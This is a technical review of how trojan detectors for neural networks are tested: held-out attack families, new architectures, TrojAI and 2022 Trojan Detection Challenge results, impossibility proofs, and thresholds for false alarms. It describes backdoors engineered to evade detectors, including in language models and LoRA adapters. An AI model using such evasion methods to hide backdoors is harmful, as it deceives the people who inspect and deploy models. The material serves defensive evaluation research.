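Grouping similar attack families matters because training on one can help a detector catch another that was withheld. In a hypothetical test with red patches, blue patches and filters, a detector might score 0.96 with red patches withheld and 0.95 with blue patches withheld. If both were withheld, leaving only filters to train on, the score might drop to 0.65. The first two scores are weak evidence of how well the detector handles new kinds of attack, because each time it had trained on nearly the same one.

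A common mistake is to withhold a family from training but use it to choose the detector. Suppose a team tests ten settings on 20 trojaned and 50 clean models, and every setting has a true AUROC of 0.75 on the withheld family. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.07. The best of the ten will score about 0.86 on average if the settings' errors are independent, and about 0.83 if they have a correlation of 0.5. The team would therefore overstate the AUROC by 0.11 or 0.08 on average. If one setting really is better, choosing it improves detection of this family, but the family can no longer be used to test how the detector handles unknown threats.

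To avoid this, the tester can repeat the procedure inside step 3. If the families are A to E and E is withheld, the tester tries each setting four times, leaving out A, B, C and D in turn, and picks the setting with the best average result on the left-out families. The tester then trains the detector on all four families with that setting and runs only this final version on E.

A detector's design can also draw on knowledge of the withheld family. *TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) describes a detector that finds a small change that fools the network on one photograph, then adds the same change to other photographs. The change tends to fool a trojaned network on more of them, because that network has learned a pattern that works on many images. Huster and Ekwedike knew that some TrojAI triggers were colour filters, which ordinary searches for small changes don't handle well, so they added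 a search for filters. Filters would therefore not be an unknown threat to this detector, even if every filter trojan were removed from its training data.

### New architectures

The same procedure can test a detector on unseen architectures. Xu and colleagues used six standard architectures for telling dogs from cats. They withheld one at a time, trained MNTD on 64 networks of each of the other five, and tested it on 16 clean and 16 trojaned networks of the withheld architecture. The AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. With so few test networks, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.14, so the differences between them are probably due to chance.

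The six architectures included two similar pairs, ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 with DenseNet-169. When one of a pair was withheld, the other stayed in the training set, but this doesn't seem to have helped the detector. It scored 0.88 on MobileNet and 0.86 on GoogLeNet, slightly above the average, though neither had a similar architecture among the six.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ARCGEN*, got much worse results for MNTD. They trained it on three architectures and tested it on those three and on three others, using classifiers of digits, photographs and traffic signs. The trojans were patches and faint whole-image patterns. They also tested their own detector, ArcGen. The averages here come from the 18 results in each group:

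| Detector | Average AUROC, known architectures | Average AUROC, new architectures | Range on new architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.44 to 0.83 |
| ArcGen | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.57 to 0.97 |

MNTD's AUROC fell by 0.23 on the new architectures and ArcGen's fell by 0.11. MNTD was also weaker here than in the original tests even on known architectures, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77 on photograph classifiers. Yang and colleagues trained it on 256 trojaned networks per architecture instead of 2,048, and used one meta-classifier for three architectures. Some of ArcGen's lead may therefore come from comparing it with a weakened MNTD.

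ArcGen, like MNTD, uses a network's outputs on a set of trained inputs. The outputs of different architectures differ even when no trojan is present, and a classifier trained on them can learn those differences by accident. ArcGen therefore passes the outputs through extra layers before classifying them. During training, a second classifier predicts the architecture from the result, and the extra layers are adjusted to make that prediction fail. Training also makes the results more similar for networks with the same trigger and target class but different architectures. On traffic-sign networks with patch triggers, dropping both training goals lowered the overall AUROC from 0.87 to 0.74. Moving the extra layers from the feature extractor into the final classifier lowered it to 0.54.

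ArcGen's success on a new architecture depends heavily on which ones it trained on. For traffic-sign networks of the type EfficientNet-B0, Yang and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Architectures in training | AUROC on EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network, SENet | 0.49 |
| Simple convolutional network, SENet, ResNet | 0.62 |
| MobileNet, SENet, ResNet | 0.90 |
| Simple convolutional network, MobileNet, SENet, ResNet | 0.73 |

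EfficientNet uses much the same building blocks as MobileNet, which may explain the jump to 0.90. But adding the simple network to that mixture lowered the score again, so more variety in training isn't always better. A single figure for "unseen architectures" would hide these differences. In another test, ArcGen was trained on three convolutional networks and tested on vision transformers, a more distant kind of network. It scored AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88 with patch triggers.

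Yang and colleagues also tested both detectors on an attack that neither had seen in training, which lays wavy stripes over the whole image. On digit classifiers with known architectures, MNTD scored 0.93 and 0.98. On new architectures, it scored 0.69 to 0.82, while ArcGen scored 0.88 to 0.90. MNTD had more trouble with the new architectures than with the new attack, perhaps because the stripes resemble the whole-image patterns in its training data.

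### Models made after the detector

The surest way to test a detector on a threat its designers did not know about is to make the test models after the detector is finished. Xu and colleagues report doing this with the trojan that survives fine-tuning, which was published after they first proposed MNTD. They did not adapt the detector to it.

TrojAI could do this on a larger scale because it kept the submitted detectors as working software. Reese and colleagues took the detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 and ran each on the models of all three rounds. They describe the results of the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team as follows:

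| Detectors from | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| December 2020 | Good for several submissions | Good | None good |
| February 2021 | Good for some submissions | Fair | Good |

Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, since the team's later detectors worked on more rounds. But the improvement is in the lower left of the table, where newer detectors run on older models that NIST had already published and the team could have trained on. The upper right, where older detectors run on newer models, is the better test of unknown threats, and the results there are weak. Other teams did no better. The ARM-UCSD team's December detectors did well on their own round but poorly on both the others, and the TrinitySRITrojAI team's February detectors did not work well even on the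 earlier rounds.

These comparisons used cross-entropy, so some of the failures may be due to poor calibration rather than poor ranking. Huster and Ekwedike used AUROC when they trained TOP on each of TrojAI's first three rounds and tested it on all three. The first round had polygon triggers, three architectures and five classes, while the next two added colour filters and had 22 architectures and up to 25 classes. TOP's AUROC averaged 0.80 when it was tested on the same round it was trained on and 0.76 when it was tested on a different one, where it ranged from 0.68 to 0.88.

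TOP lost little because it needs to learn little from the training models. It measures how well image changes that fool the model carry over from one image to another, at various strengths, and combines the measurements with logistic regression. Huster and Ekwedike allowed only positive weights, since a trojan should only increase this transfer, and the restriction makes it harder to fit the peculiarities of one round. However, TOP was weaker within a round. Its AUROC in the first round was 0.87, while the best entry reached 0.97 on the holdout models. Someone who expects new kinds of model may still prefer a detector with consistently mediocre results to one that does very well only on familiar models.

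### Round 13

TrojAI's thirteenth round, from February 2023, used object detection models, and the triggers in the training models differed from those in the test models. The linear weight detector of Huster and colleagues had AUROCs between 0.89 and 1.00 in five other rounds but only 0.52 in this one. None of the seven versions they tried scored above 0.56. They conclude that the method is sensitive to major changes in the distribution of clean and trojaned models.

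Results from other rounds are evidence against two simpler explanations. The detector scored 0.96 on the object detectors of August 2022, so object detection isn't too hard for the method in general. A lack of training models is also unlikely to be the main reason, because round 13 had about 40 for each architecture, as did the question-answering round of August 2023, where the detector scored 0.97.

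But the triggers may not have been the only difficulty. According to NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, some models worked on artificial street scenes and others on aerial photographs. The trojans had four different effects, and some worked only if the trigger had the right location, colour, texture or shape. Another weight-based detector, from the SRI team, also failed on round 13. This detector, which analyses the gradients of the weights, scored 0.51, compared with 0.90 on the image classifiers of September 2022. Reese and colleagues suggest that such diverse triggers may leave inconsistent traces in the weights. That could defeat a detector even if the training and test models were produced in the same way.

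To distinguish between the two explanations, the testers could set aside some of the training models at random, build the detector from the rest and score it on those set aside. If it did well on these but badly on the test models, that would suggest the difference between the training and test sets was the cause. If it did badly on both, the round would be hard for this method even without new triggers. Huster and colleagues already used random splits like this to tune the detector, so the control would take little extra work.

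The best competing entry used a form of trigger inversion and was the only method to get an AUROC above 0.8, reaching 0.93. This makes sense because a trigger search examines how each suspect model behaves and depends less on the model's resemblance to earlier ones. The SRI team improved its result to 0.76 by switching from analysing gradients to counting which classes of object the model confused on altered images.

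The gap between 0.52 and 0.93 still overstates the advantage of trigger inversion on unknown threats. Huster and colleagues ran one method on every round, while the competing teams generally adapted theirs to the round. The training data did not include the new triggers, but those teams could use their scores on the test models to learn which changes to their detectors helped.

The linear detector did much better with new triggers in a simpler experiment. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. One trigger was a checkerboard, which strongly changes a few pixels, and the other was a watermark, which faintly changes many. They trained the detector on clean networks and networks with one trigger, and tested it on other clean networks and networks with the other trigger:

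| Network | Trigger in training | Trigger in test | AUROC unsorted | AUROC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorted weights, the detector evidently found a trace that both triggers leave. The unsorted results don't show how new triggers affect the detector, because without sorting it also did poorly on these networks when the triggers were familiar.

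This success is consistent with the failure in round 13. The clothing experiment changed only the trigger and kept the same pictures, two architectures and training method. Round 13 also mixed several kinds of images and effects. The clothing experiment therefore shows that a linear detector can detect trojans with a new trigger if everything else is familiar.

### Why one withheld family is not enough

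A detector finds a withheld family if that family leaves a trace like those of the families in its training data. Another family may leave a different trace or none that the detector can measure. In the clothing experiment, the result also depended on which family the detector was trained on. Among the fully connected networks, a detector trained on checkerboards found every watermark trojan, but one trained on watermarks had an AUROC of only 0.83 on checkerboards.

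Huster and Ekwedike tested more combinations on a smaller set of clothing networks. They used four triggers: a checkerboard, a watermark, and two that reverse the brightness of particular pixels, one affecting three pixels and the other a single pixel. They trained TOP on one trigger and tested it on another, which gives 12 combinations. The cross-entropy ranged from 0.03 to 0.43, and nine of the 12 results were below TrojAI's pass mark of 0.3465. The best two results, 0.03 and 0.07, were far lower than the rest and came from training on one pixel-reversing trigger and testing on the other. Withholding only one of these two triggers from training would have made TOP look much better at handling new triggers than it is.

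The experiment is a limited test of detection, though. TOP used a single measurement here, so the training models were only used to convert it into a probability and could not change the ranking. The differences in cross-entropy therefore reflect calibration and how hard each trigger is to find. The set also had only 20 trojaned networks, about five per trigger.

In a test on unknown attacks, each withheld family is one data point, however many models it contains. A thousand models with colour filters can be used to measure precisely how well a detector finds colour filters, but they still represent only one new family. Suppose a tester picks families at random from all those that attackers might use, and a detector passes on every one. By the same calculation as for a detector that finds every trojan in a test, one pass shows with 95% confidence only that the detector works on at least 5%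 of families. Five passes raise this minimum to 55%, and ten raise it to 74%.

Even these limits are too generous, because testers can't pick at random from all possible attacks. They use published attacks or ones they can invent, and many of those are variations on a patch. They also tend to choose strong trojans that are easy to reproduce. An attacker who knows which families of attack a detector handles well can choose a different one.

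## Testing against attackers who try to avoid detection

A fixed benchmark measures how well a detector finds trojans that were not designed to evade it. The testers train the models first, and developers then adjust their detectors for weeks or months, getting a new score after each submission, while the trojans stay the same. A real attacker can download a published detector, run it on a trojaned model and release the model only if the detector misses the trojan. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that TrojAI explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent, and they list trojans that adapt to defences as a subject for future research.

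An attacker can gain a lot by retrying. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the trojans in a benchmark. If an attacker makes ten trojaned models and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 50 models it is 92%. Real attempts are not independent, because a detector that catches one trojan will probably catch a near copy. But an attacker who understands the detector can do better than retrying at random. One of the TrojAI teams built an attack called GRASP that evaded gradient-guided trigger searches while keeping the trojan functional. One team's trigger searches had achieved AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.92 in the first four image rounds, where the trojans were not adapted in this way.

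### The detection track of the 2022 challenge

A two-sided competition gives some entrants a reason to evade the detectors. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, had tracks for finding trojans and for hiding them. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that 193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries. The final round tested entrants' detectors on trojans built with a method from the evasion track.

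For the detection track, the organisers trained 3,000 image classifiers, half of them trojaned, and divided them equally into training, validation and test sets. They had already made the trojans harder to detect than usual. On the test set, Neural Cleanse, which searches for triggers, had an AUROC of 0.74. MNTD, the meta-classifier of Xu and colleagues, and ABS, which stimulates neurons to find suspicious ones, both had 0.63. The winning team, Exness, had 0.9998. Of the 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of trojaned and clean networks in the test set, Exness ranked the clean network above the trojaned one in about 50, and Neural Cleanse did so in about 66,000.

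Exness trained simple regression models on simple statistics of the weights in each layer. This was possible because the organisers provided 1,000 labelled networks with the same kinds of attack as the test set. Neural Cleanse and ABS make little use of such examples. MNTD learns from them, but it had only 250 for each of the four image collections, about a sixteenth as many as in its original tests. The established detectors may also have done worse than their authors' own versions would have. In *Primary Round Concluded* (2022), a forum post, the organiser mmazeika wrote that the organisers had reimplemented Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS, and had not yet asked the original authors to check the results.

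Some of the winners' success in the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) may have come from a confounder. The trojaned networks were trained with a different procedure from the clean ones, which could have left traces in the weights unrelated to a trigger. The rules banned obvious loopholes, such as leftover counters in the model files, but allowed every feature derived from the trained weights. The organisers could have tested for this confounder by putting some clean networks through the same procedure without a trigger and checking whether the detectors flagged them.

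In two further tracks, all the networks were trojaned, and entrants had to work out what the trojan did. In one, they named the class that the network assigned to every image containing the trigger. In the other, they located the trigger patch and were scored on the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area the two covered.

| Task | Measure | Best established detector | Best entrant |
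|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the trojan | AUROC | 0.74 | 0.9998 |
| Name the target class | Accuracy | 56% | 99% |
| Locate the trigger patch | Shared area | 7% | 28% |

Detecting a trojan was therefore much easier than recovering its trigger. A detector may correctly flag a model without giving the user a trigger to confirm the result.

### The evasion track and its scoring flaw

In the evasion track, each team trained 200 trojaned networks that classified handwritten digits. The organisers prescribed the triggers and target classes and required an average attack success rate of at least 97%, so nobody could win with trojans that didn't work. A server then ran three detectors on these networks and on 200 clean ones. A team's score was the highest of the three AUROCs, and the team with the lowest score won.

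The AUROC for detection was 0.94 on ordinary trojans, 0.74 on the organisers' own hard-to-detect trojans, and 0.49, 0.53 and 0.54 on the top three entries. With 200 networks of each kind, a detector that guesses would score 0.5, with a margin of error of about 0.06, so all three entries' scores are consistent with guessing, and the order of the three teams may be due to chance.

The most striking result is that MNTD performed at chance level even with 160 labelled examples of exactly the attack it faced. The server trained MNTD on four-fifths of each team's own trojaned networks, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until it had tested all of them. Mazeika and colleagues know of no earlier case in which trojans completely evaded MNTD under these conditions. However, 160 is again far fewer examples than MNTD had in its original tests.

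The other two detectors did not learn from the submitted networks, which led to a flaw in the scoring. An AUROC far below 0.5 is as informative as one equally far above it, but the scoring counted it as good evasion, so teams had a reason to push the AUROC of these two detectors as low as they could.

Suppose the three detectors have AUROCs of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 on a team's networks. Taking the highest as the team's score gives 0.50, which suggests perfect evasion, even though reversing the third detector's scores would give an AUROC of 0.90. A better rule would replace each AUROC, A, with the larger of A and 1 − A before taking the highest. The team would then score 0.90, and no team could score below 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning entries still beat the organisers' own trojans after allowing for this flaw.

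Reversing a detector helps only if the defender knows that attackers have pushed its scores down, and the reversed detector would miss ordinary trojans. A defender who expects both evasive and ordinary trojans could flag any network whose score is unusually high or low compared with clean networks. This would catch somewhat fewer ordinary trojans than the original detector at the same false-alarm rate.

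### The final round

For the final round, the organisers built 500 new trojaned digit classifiers using the method of NJUST, the runner-up in the evasion track, and added 500 clean ones. The established detectors did badly again, with AUROCs of 0.60 for Neural Cleanse, 0.50 for MNTD and 0.49 for ABS. Only Neural Cleanse did clearly better than guessing, since the margin of error with this many networks is about 0.04. The three detectors in the evasion track did not include Neural Cleanse or ABS, so NJUST's trojans also evaded detectors they were not built to evade.

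The trojans designed to avoid detection did not evade the best entrants' detectors. Two teams, Di Tang and IUB, had an AUROC of 1.00, and Exness had 0.997. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors gives no strong assurance that a trojan will evade others. One likely reason is that all three detectors in the evasion track examined how a network behaves, while IUB and Exness analysed its weights. An attacker who hides a trojan from tests of behaviour may still leave traces in the weights.

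The final round had no training set. In *Final Round Dataset* (2022), another forum post, mmazeika wrote that the organisers wanted to test existing detectors on a changed attack. The official page *Tracks* told entrants to use their methods "without modification". This makes the perfect scores more impressive than the perfect score in the detection track, where the winners had labelled examples of the attack they faced.

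Even so, the final round changed only the method of inserting the trojan. The digits, the network architecture and the kinds of trigger were the same as before, and the detection track's training set had included about 125 trojaned and 125 clean digit classifiers. The rules also let teams use statistics of the whole unlabelled test set, for example by sorting the networks into clusters. In a batch of 1,000 networks, half of them trojaned, two clusters may stand out even if the detector was never trained on the attack, but someone inspecting a single downloaded model can't use clustering.

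The attackers also had no chance to respond to the new detectors. NJUST developed its method against the three detectors in the evasion track, while Exness and IUB were developing their detectors. The final round therefore tested the winning detectors on an unfamiliar attack, but not on an attacker who had studied them. That would have required another round, in which the evasion teams received copies of the winning detectors.

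### Can one detector find every trojan?

A competition includes only a few attacks, so it cannot settle whether a universal detector is possible. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat this as a statistical question. In their model, someone collects N training examples from a clean distribution, and a coin toss determines whether an attacker interferes. If so, the attacker has a fixed probability of replacing each example with one from a different distribution. A standard algorithm then trains a network on the data, and the detector has to determine whether the attacker interfered.

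The detector's error rate is the average of its false-alarm rate and the share of attacks it misses, so guessing gives 50%. A universal detector has an error rate of, say, 10% only if its error rate is at most 10% for every permitted combination of clean distribution and attack.

Detection is impossible if poisoned examples have the same distribution as clean ones, so Pichler and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting the overlap between the two distributions. The overlap is the sum, over all possible examples, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If the overlap is 0.001, someone who knew both distributions could tell which one a single example came from with an error rate of 0.05%.

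They then compare four detectors, each with more information than the one before:

| Detector | Information |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | The trained network and some extra clean examples |
| Type 1 | The training data and some extra clean examples |
| Type 2 | The training data and the exact clean distribution |
| Type 3 | The training data, the exact clean distribution and the attacker's distribution |

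Type 0 is an ordinary trojan detector. Type 1 can do anything Type 0 can, because it can train the network itself, and Type 2 can generate any number of clean examples. Any task that is impossible for Type 2 is therefore also impossible for Types 0 and 1.

Type 3's task is often easy. Suppose the distributions don't overlap and the attacker replaces each of 100 examples with probability 5%. The detector can recognise any poisoned example, so it is wrong only if the attacker replaced none. Its error rate is ½ × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.3%.

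Pichler and colleagues prove that detectors without access to the attacker's distribution (Types 0 to 2) cannot guarantee an error rate below 50% if the number of possible examples is unlimited. For every such detector, some combination of clean distribution and attack brings its error rate arbitrarily close to 50%.

For example, suppose there are 10 billion possible examples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker picks 10 million at random and draws every poisoned example from those, so the overlap is 0.001. If the training set consists of 100 poisoned examples, the chance that any of them appears twice is about 0.05%. Without a repeat, the detector can't distinguish the data from a clean sample, because the attacker's selection is secret. With 10,000 examples there would be about five repeated pairs, which would reveal the attack because a clean sample of that size would almost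 never contain any.

When the number of possible examples is finite, the minimum number of training examples the detector needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible ones. For an error rate of 10% and an overlap of up to 0.001, the minimum is about 60 for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, it is at least 10⁹⁴², because there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images of that size. Collecting more clean examples for comparison doesn't lower the minimum, which applies even to a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly.

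Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when there are few possible examples. Their detector counts how often each example occurs in the training data and compares the counts with the clean distribution. With ten possible examples, a poisoning rate of 20% and an overlap of up to 0.1, about 9,250 training examples are enough to guarantee an error rate below 5%. However, the detector needs the training data, so this guarantee doesn't apply when only the network is available.

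### How much the theorem rules out

The impossibility theorem is about the worst case, which in its proof is far from ordinary machine learning. In that case, every possible example is equally likely, so a given image of random noise is as likely as a given picture of a digit. If an example consists of an image and a label, every label is also equally likely for every image, and no classifier could learn anything from the clean data. Real images are a tiny and highly structured part of what is possible, which gives a detector much more information to use.

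The definition also counts a network as attacked if somebody replaced training examples, even when the network has no working backdoor. A real attacker needs a trigger that works reliably, and training a network to respond to it may leave a pattern that the attacker in the proof never has to create.

The theorem therefore leaves open whether a detector can find working trojans in networks trained on real data, or all trojans of a restricted kind. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios, and the winners of the 2022 challenge are an example. The theorem rules out a guarantee that a detector will find every backdoor regardless of the data and the attack, so anyone who offers a guarantee has to state what it assumes about both.

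Pichler and colleagues also give an example in which the attack does change a classifier. The detector tests whether one summary of the training data looks normal. An attacker who knows which summary it uses replaces about half of 150 examples and shifts the classifier's decisions, but the test finds nothing unusual (p = 0.24). A detector that checked a different summary could have detected the change, much as the weight-based detectors found trojans that had evaded MNTD.

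*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient algorithm can find certain backdoors. In some simple types of model, this holds even with full access to the weights.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers can't get this kind of protection if they work only through the labels of poisoned training data. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a network which inputs are triggers, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted this reconstruction. But someone inspecting a downloaded model rarely has examples of triggered inputs. Reconstructing a trigger rule is also a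 different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

### What an evaluator should state

Pichler and colleagues recommend letting the attacker adapt to the detector, and not the reverse. A tester can do this by freezing the detector, giving it to people who did not help build it, and letting them develop an attack. The tester should then use the attackers' method to build new models with new triggers, as the organisers of the 2022 challenge did for the final round. Scoring only the models that the attackers selected could exaggerate their success, since some may have evaded detection by luck. The tester must also check that each trojan still works.

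A published result should state what the attackers knew, who moved last and what examples the detector had. The three contests in the 2022 challenge differ on all of these:

| Contest | What the attackers knew | Who moved last | Examples the detectors had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection track | The established detectors | The detector builders | 1,000 labelled networks with the same kinds of attack |
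| Evasion track | That MNTD would be one of the detectors | The attackers, though the server retrained MNTD on each entry | For MNTD, 160 of the entry's trojaned networks at a time |
| Final round | The established detectors, but not the entrants' new ones | Neither side, under the rules | Labelled networks from the detection track, plus the unlabelled test set |

"The attackers knew the detector" can mean that they had read a paper about it, that they could submit models and see the scores, or that they had the code and the threshold. Evaluators should specify which, and how many times the attackers could run the detector. They should also give the detection rate before and after the attackers adapted. For example, a hypothetical detector might find 95% of the trojans in a fixed benchmark but only 40% after a team has had its code for a month. Both figures are useful because only some attackers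 will make the effort to adapt.

A successful evasion proves that the detector has a weakness, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it has none. If one student fails to evade a detector after a weekend of trying, a more skilled team might still succeed. The result therefore includes how many people tried, how experienced they were, and how much time and computing power they had.

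## Setting a threshold and measuring false alarms

A user who receives a model has to install it or reject it, so the detector's score has to be turned into a yes or no, usually by setting a threshold and flagging every model that scores above it. A test measures the detection rate and the false-alarm rate fairly only if the tester chooses the threshold before seeing how the test models score.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the test scores makes any detector look better. If the tester sets it just above the highest-scoring clean model in the test set, the measured false-alarm rate is always zero. If the tester picks the threshold that classifies the most models correctly, even a detector that guesses at random appears to beat chance. On average, it gets 64% of the models right with six clean and six trojaned models, and 56% with 50 of each.

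### Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate

The invented detectors A and B had the same AUROC, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% their detection rates were 80% and 5%. Their scores were unusual, with many exact ties, but ordinary bell curves can produce the same effect. Suppose that clean models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. Here are three hypothetical detectors whose trojaned models have different means and spreads:

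| Trojaned models' mean score | Standard deviation | AUROC | Detection rate at 10% false alarms | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 62% | 4% |
| 1.81 | 1 | 0.90 | 70% | 30% |
| 4.05 | 3 | 0.90 | 82% | 72% |

One would expect a wide spread if some attack families leave strong traces and others leave hardly any. The detector in the bottom row finds most trojans with few false alarms, but it gives some trojaned models lower scores than nearly all clean ones. The detector in the top row gives nearly every trojaned model a moderately high score, but about one clean model in ten also scores that high, so the detector is almost useless for screening large numbers of mostly clean models.

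### How many clean models a low rate requires

If a test produces no false alarms, the upper limit for the false-alarm rate, f, can be calculated in the same way as the lower limit for the detection rate when a detector catches every trojan. With 100 clean models, solving (1 − f)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives f ≈ 0.03, so we can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3%.

To show that a detector's false alarm rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 clean models with no alarms, 473 with one alarm or 628 with two. The detector's true rate must be well below 1% for it to pass reliably. A detector with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of raising no alarms on 299 clean models.

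The test sets in TrojAI's first 12 rounds had between 50 and 252 clean models. Even with no false alarms on 252 clean models, a detector could have shown only that its false-alarm rate was below 1.2%.

### Using clean models' scores

The simplest rule is to score some clean models and put the threshold at the highest score. If there are n of them and a new clean model comes from the same process, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score. The new model therefore sets off a false alarm with probability 1/(n + 1). This is an average over all the sets of clean models that the tester might have used, and an unlucky set gives a much higher rate:

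| Clean models used to set the threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Rate exceeded in one case out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 20 | 5% | 14% |
| 99 | 1% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1% |

The rule needs no trojaned models, so a new kind of attack can't change the false-alarm rate. The attack can still lower the detection rate, which the rule doesn't control. With more clean models, the tester can use a lower quantile, such as the score that 95% of them fall below.

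Setting a threshold and measuring false alarms takes much less work for detectors that look for triggered inputs than for those that judge whole models, because 300 clean prompts are easy to collect, while training 300 clean models may take weeks. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector of triggered prompts that uses 50 clean prompts to set a threshold with a target of 5% false alarms, and another 50 to check it.

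### Using clean and trojaned models

A tester who has both clean and trojaned models can use the scores of both to set the threshold. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did this for their detector of trojaned LoRA adapters. They set aside a random fifth of their development adapters, about 80 clean and 20 trojaned. If every trojaned adapter scored higher than every clean one, they put the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest trojaned score. If the scores overlapped, they would choose the threshold with the largest Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

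Youden's J is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a percentage point of missed trojans counts the same as a point of false alarms. Suppose one threshold finds 70% of trojans with 1% false alarms and another finds 95% with 20%. J is 0.69 for the first and 0.75 for the second, so maximizing J means choosing the threshold that flags one clean model in five. Someone who needs a low false-alarm rate should fix that rate first and then measure how many trojans the detector finds.

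None of the 50 clean test adapters for each language model set off an alarm, so each detector's false-alarm rate is probably below 6%. These adapters were trained on four datasets, with tasks such as following instructions and solving school mathematics problems. The development adapters also used all four datasets, so the test does not measure the false-alarm rate for adapters trained on unfamiliar tasks.

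A threshold can fail on new models even when the detector's scores still separate trojaned models from clean ones perfectly. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) examined adapters that teach a language model to recognise malicious prompts. One detector measures how unevenly the weight changes are spread across the adapter. It had an AUROC of 1.00 at each of three ranks (an adapter's rank determines how many weights it has). But the threshold set for rank 16 found no trojans at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. Users can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, so they can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each rank.

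On a larger language model, even the ranking was poor, with an AUROC of 0.65, though this figure is very uncertain because the test had only four clean adapters. Lelle also tried a detector that puts various phrases in front of a prompt and records how the answers change. The threshold set on the smaller model still worked on the larger one, perhaps because rates of changed answers are easier to compare between models than the sizes of weights.

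### Using a theoretical distribution

A formula for how clean models' scores vary lets a tester set a very low false-alarm rate with few clean models. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) takes this approach with a detector called MIST, which is meant for an organisation that updates a clean image classifier with data it can't fully check.

MIST first measures how much a clean update normally changes the network:

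1. Split the trusted training data in half, train a network on one half and fine-tune it on the other.
2. For each class, make a histogram of the values inside the last convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning, and measure the distance between the two histograms.
3. Repeat this for 15 splits and calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the distances.

For a suspect update with distances x, MIST calculates

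D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

which is large if the network has changed in an unusual way. If clean distances follow a multidimensional bell curve, and μ and Σ are exact, D² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per class. With ten classes, only 0.1% of clean updates exceed 29.6, so MIST uses that as its threshold.

However, 15 splits are far too few to estimate μ and Σ precisely. If MIST estimated them in the usual way, about 54% of clean updates would exceed 29.6, even if the data were exactly normally distributed. For a task with 43 classes, the usual estimate of Σ would have no inverse. Pasini and colleagues reduce these problems by pulling the estimate of Σ towards a simpler matrix, but then D² no longer follows a chi-squared distribution exactly. The 0.1% is therefore a target, and the real rate can only be measured by testing clean models.

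They tested MIST and three older detectors on ten clean models for each of four image collections, and on ten trojaned models for each collection and each of eight attacks. Adding up their results gives:

| Detector | Clean models flagged | Trojaned models found |
|---|---|---|
| MIST | 0 of 40 | 89% |
| ABS | 3 of 40 | 53% |
| FeatuRE | 6 of 40 | 64% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12 of 40 | 58% |

The published table repeats the clean results beside each attack, so it could look as if 320 clean models were tested when there were only 40. MIST raised no false alarms on those 40, which shows only that its false alarm rate is probably below 7%, a limit 70 times the target. MIST also had an advantage over the other detectors because it uses a clean earlier version of the model and they don't.

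Pasini and colleagues then added another clean round of fine-tuning before the suspect update, without recalculating μ and Σ. MIST flagged six of the 40 clean models. At the target rate of 0.1%, even one false alarm would have been unlikely. The share of trojans found rose slightly, to 93%, so the extra training seems to have raised the scores of both clean and trojaned models. The researchers recommend recalculating the reference values when new clean data becomes available.

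### Thresholds from a handful of clean models

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, studied small language models and had even fewer clean ones. The detector measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the network's response to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, and compares this with a few clean fine-tuned models. A suspect model's score is its most unusual value for any token. The threshold is the highest score among clean models not used in the comparison.

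All the ordinary backdoors scored above the threshold, but so did two clean models, at 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold. Khilar had trained these two at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which makes the weight changes smaller. The detector had given no false alarms when every model had the same training settings.

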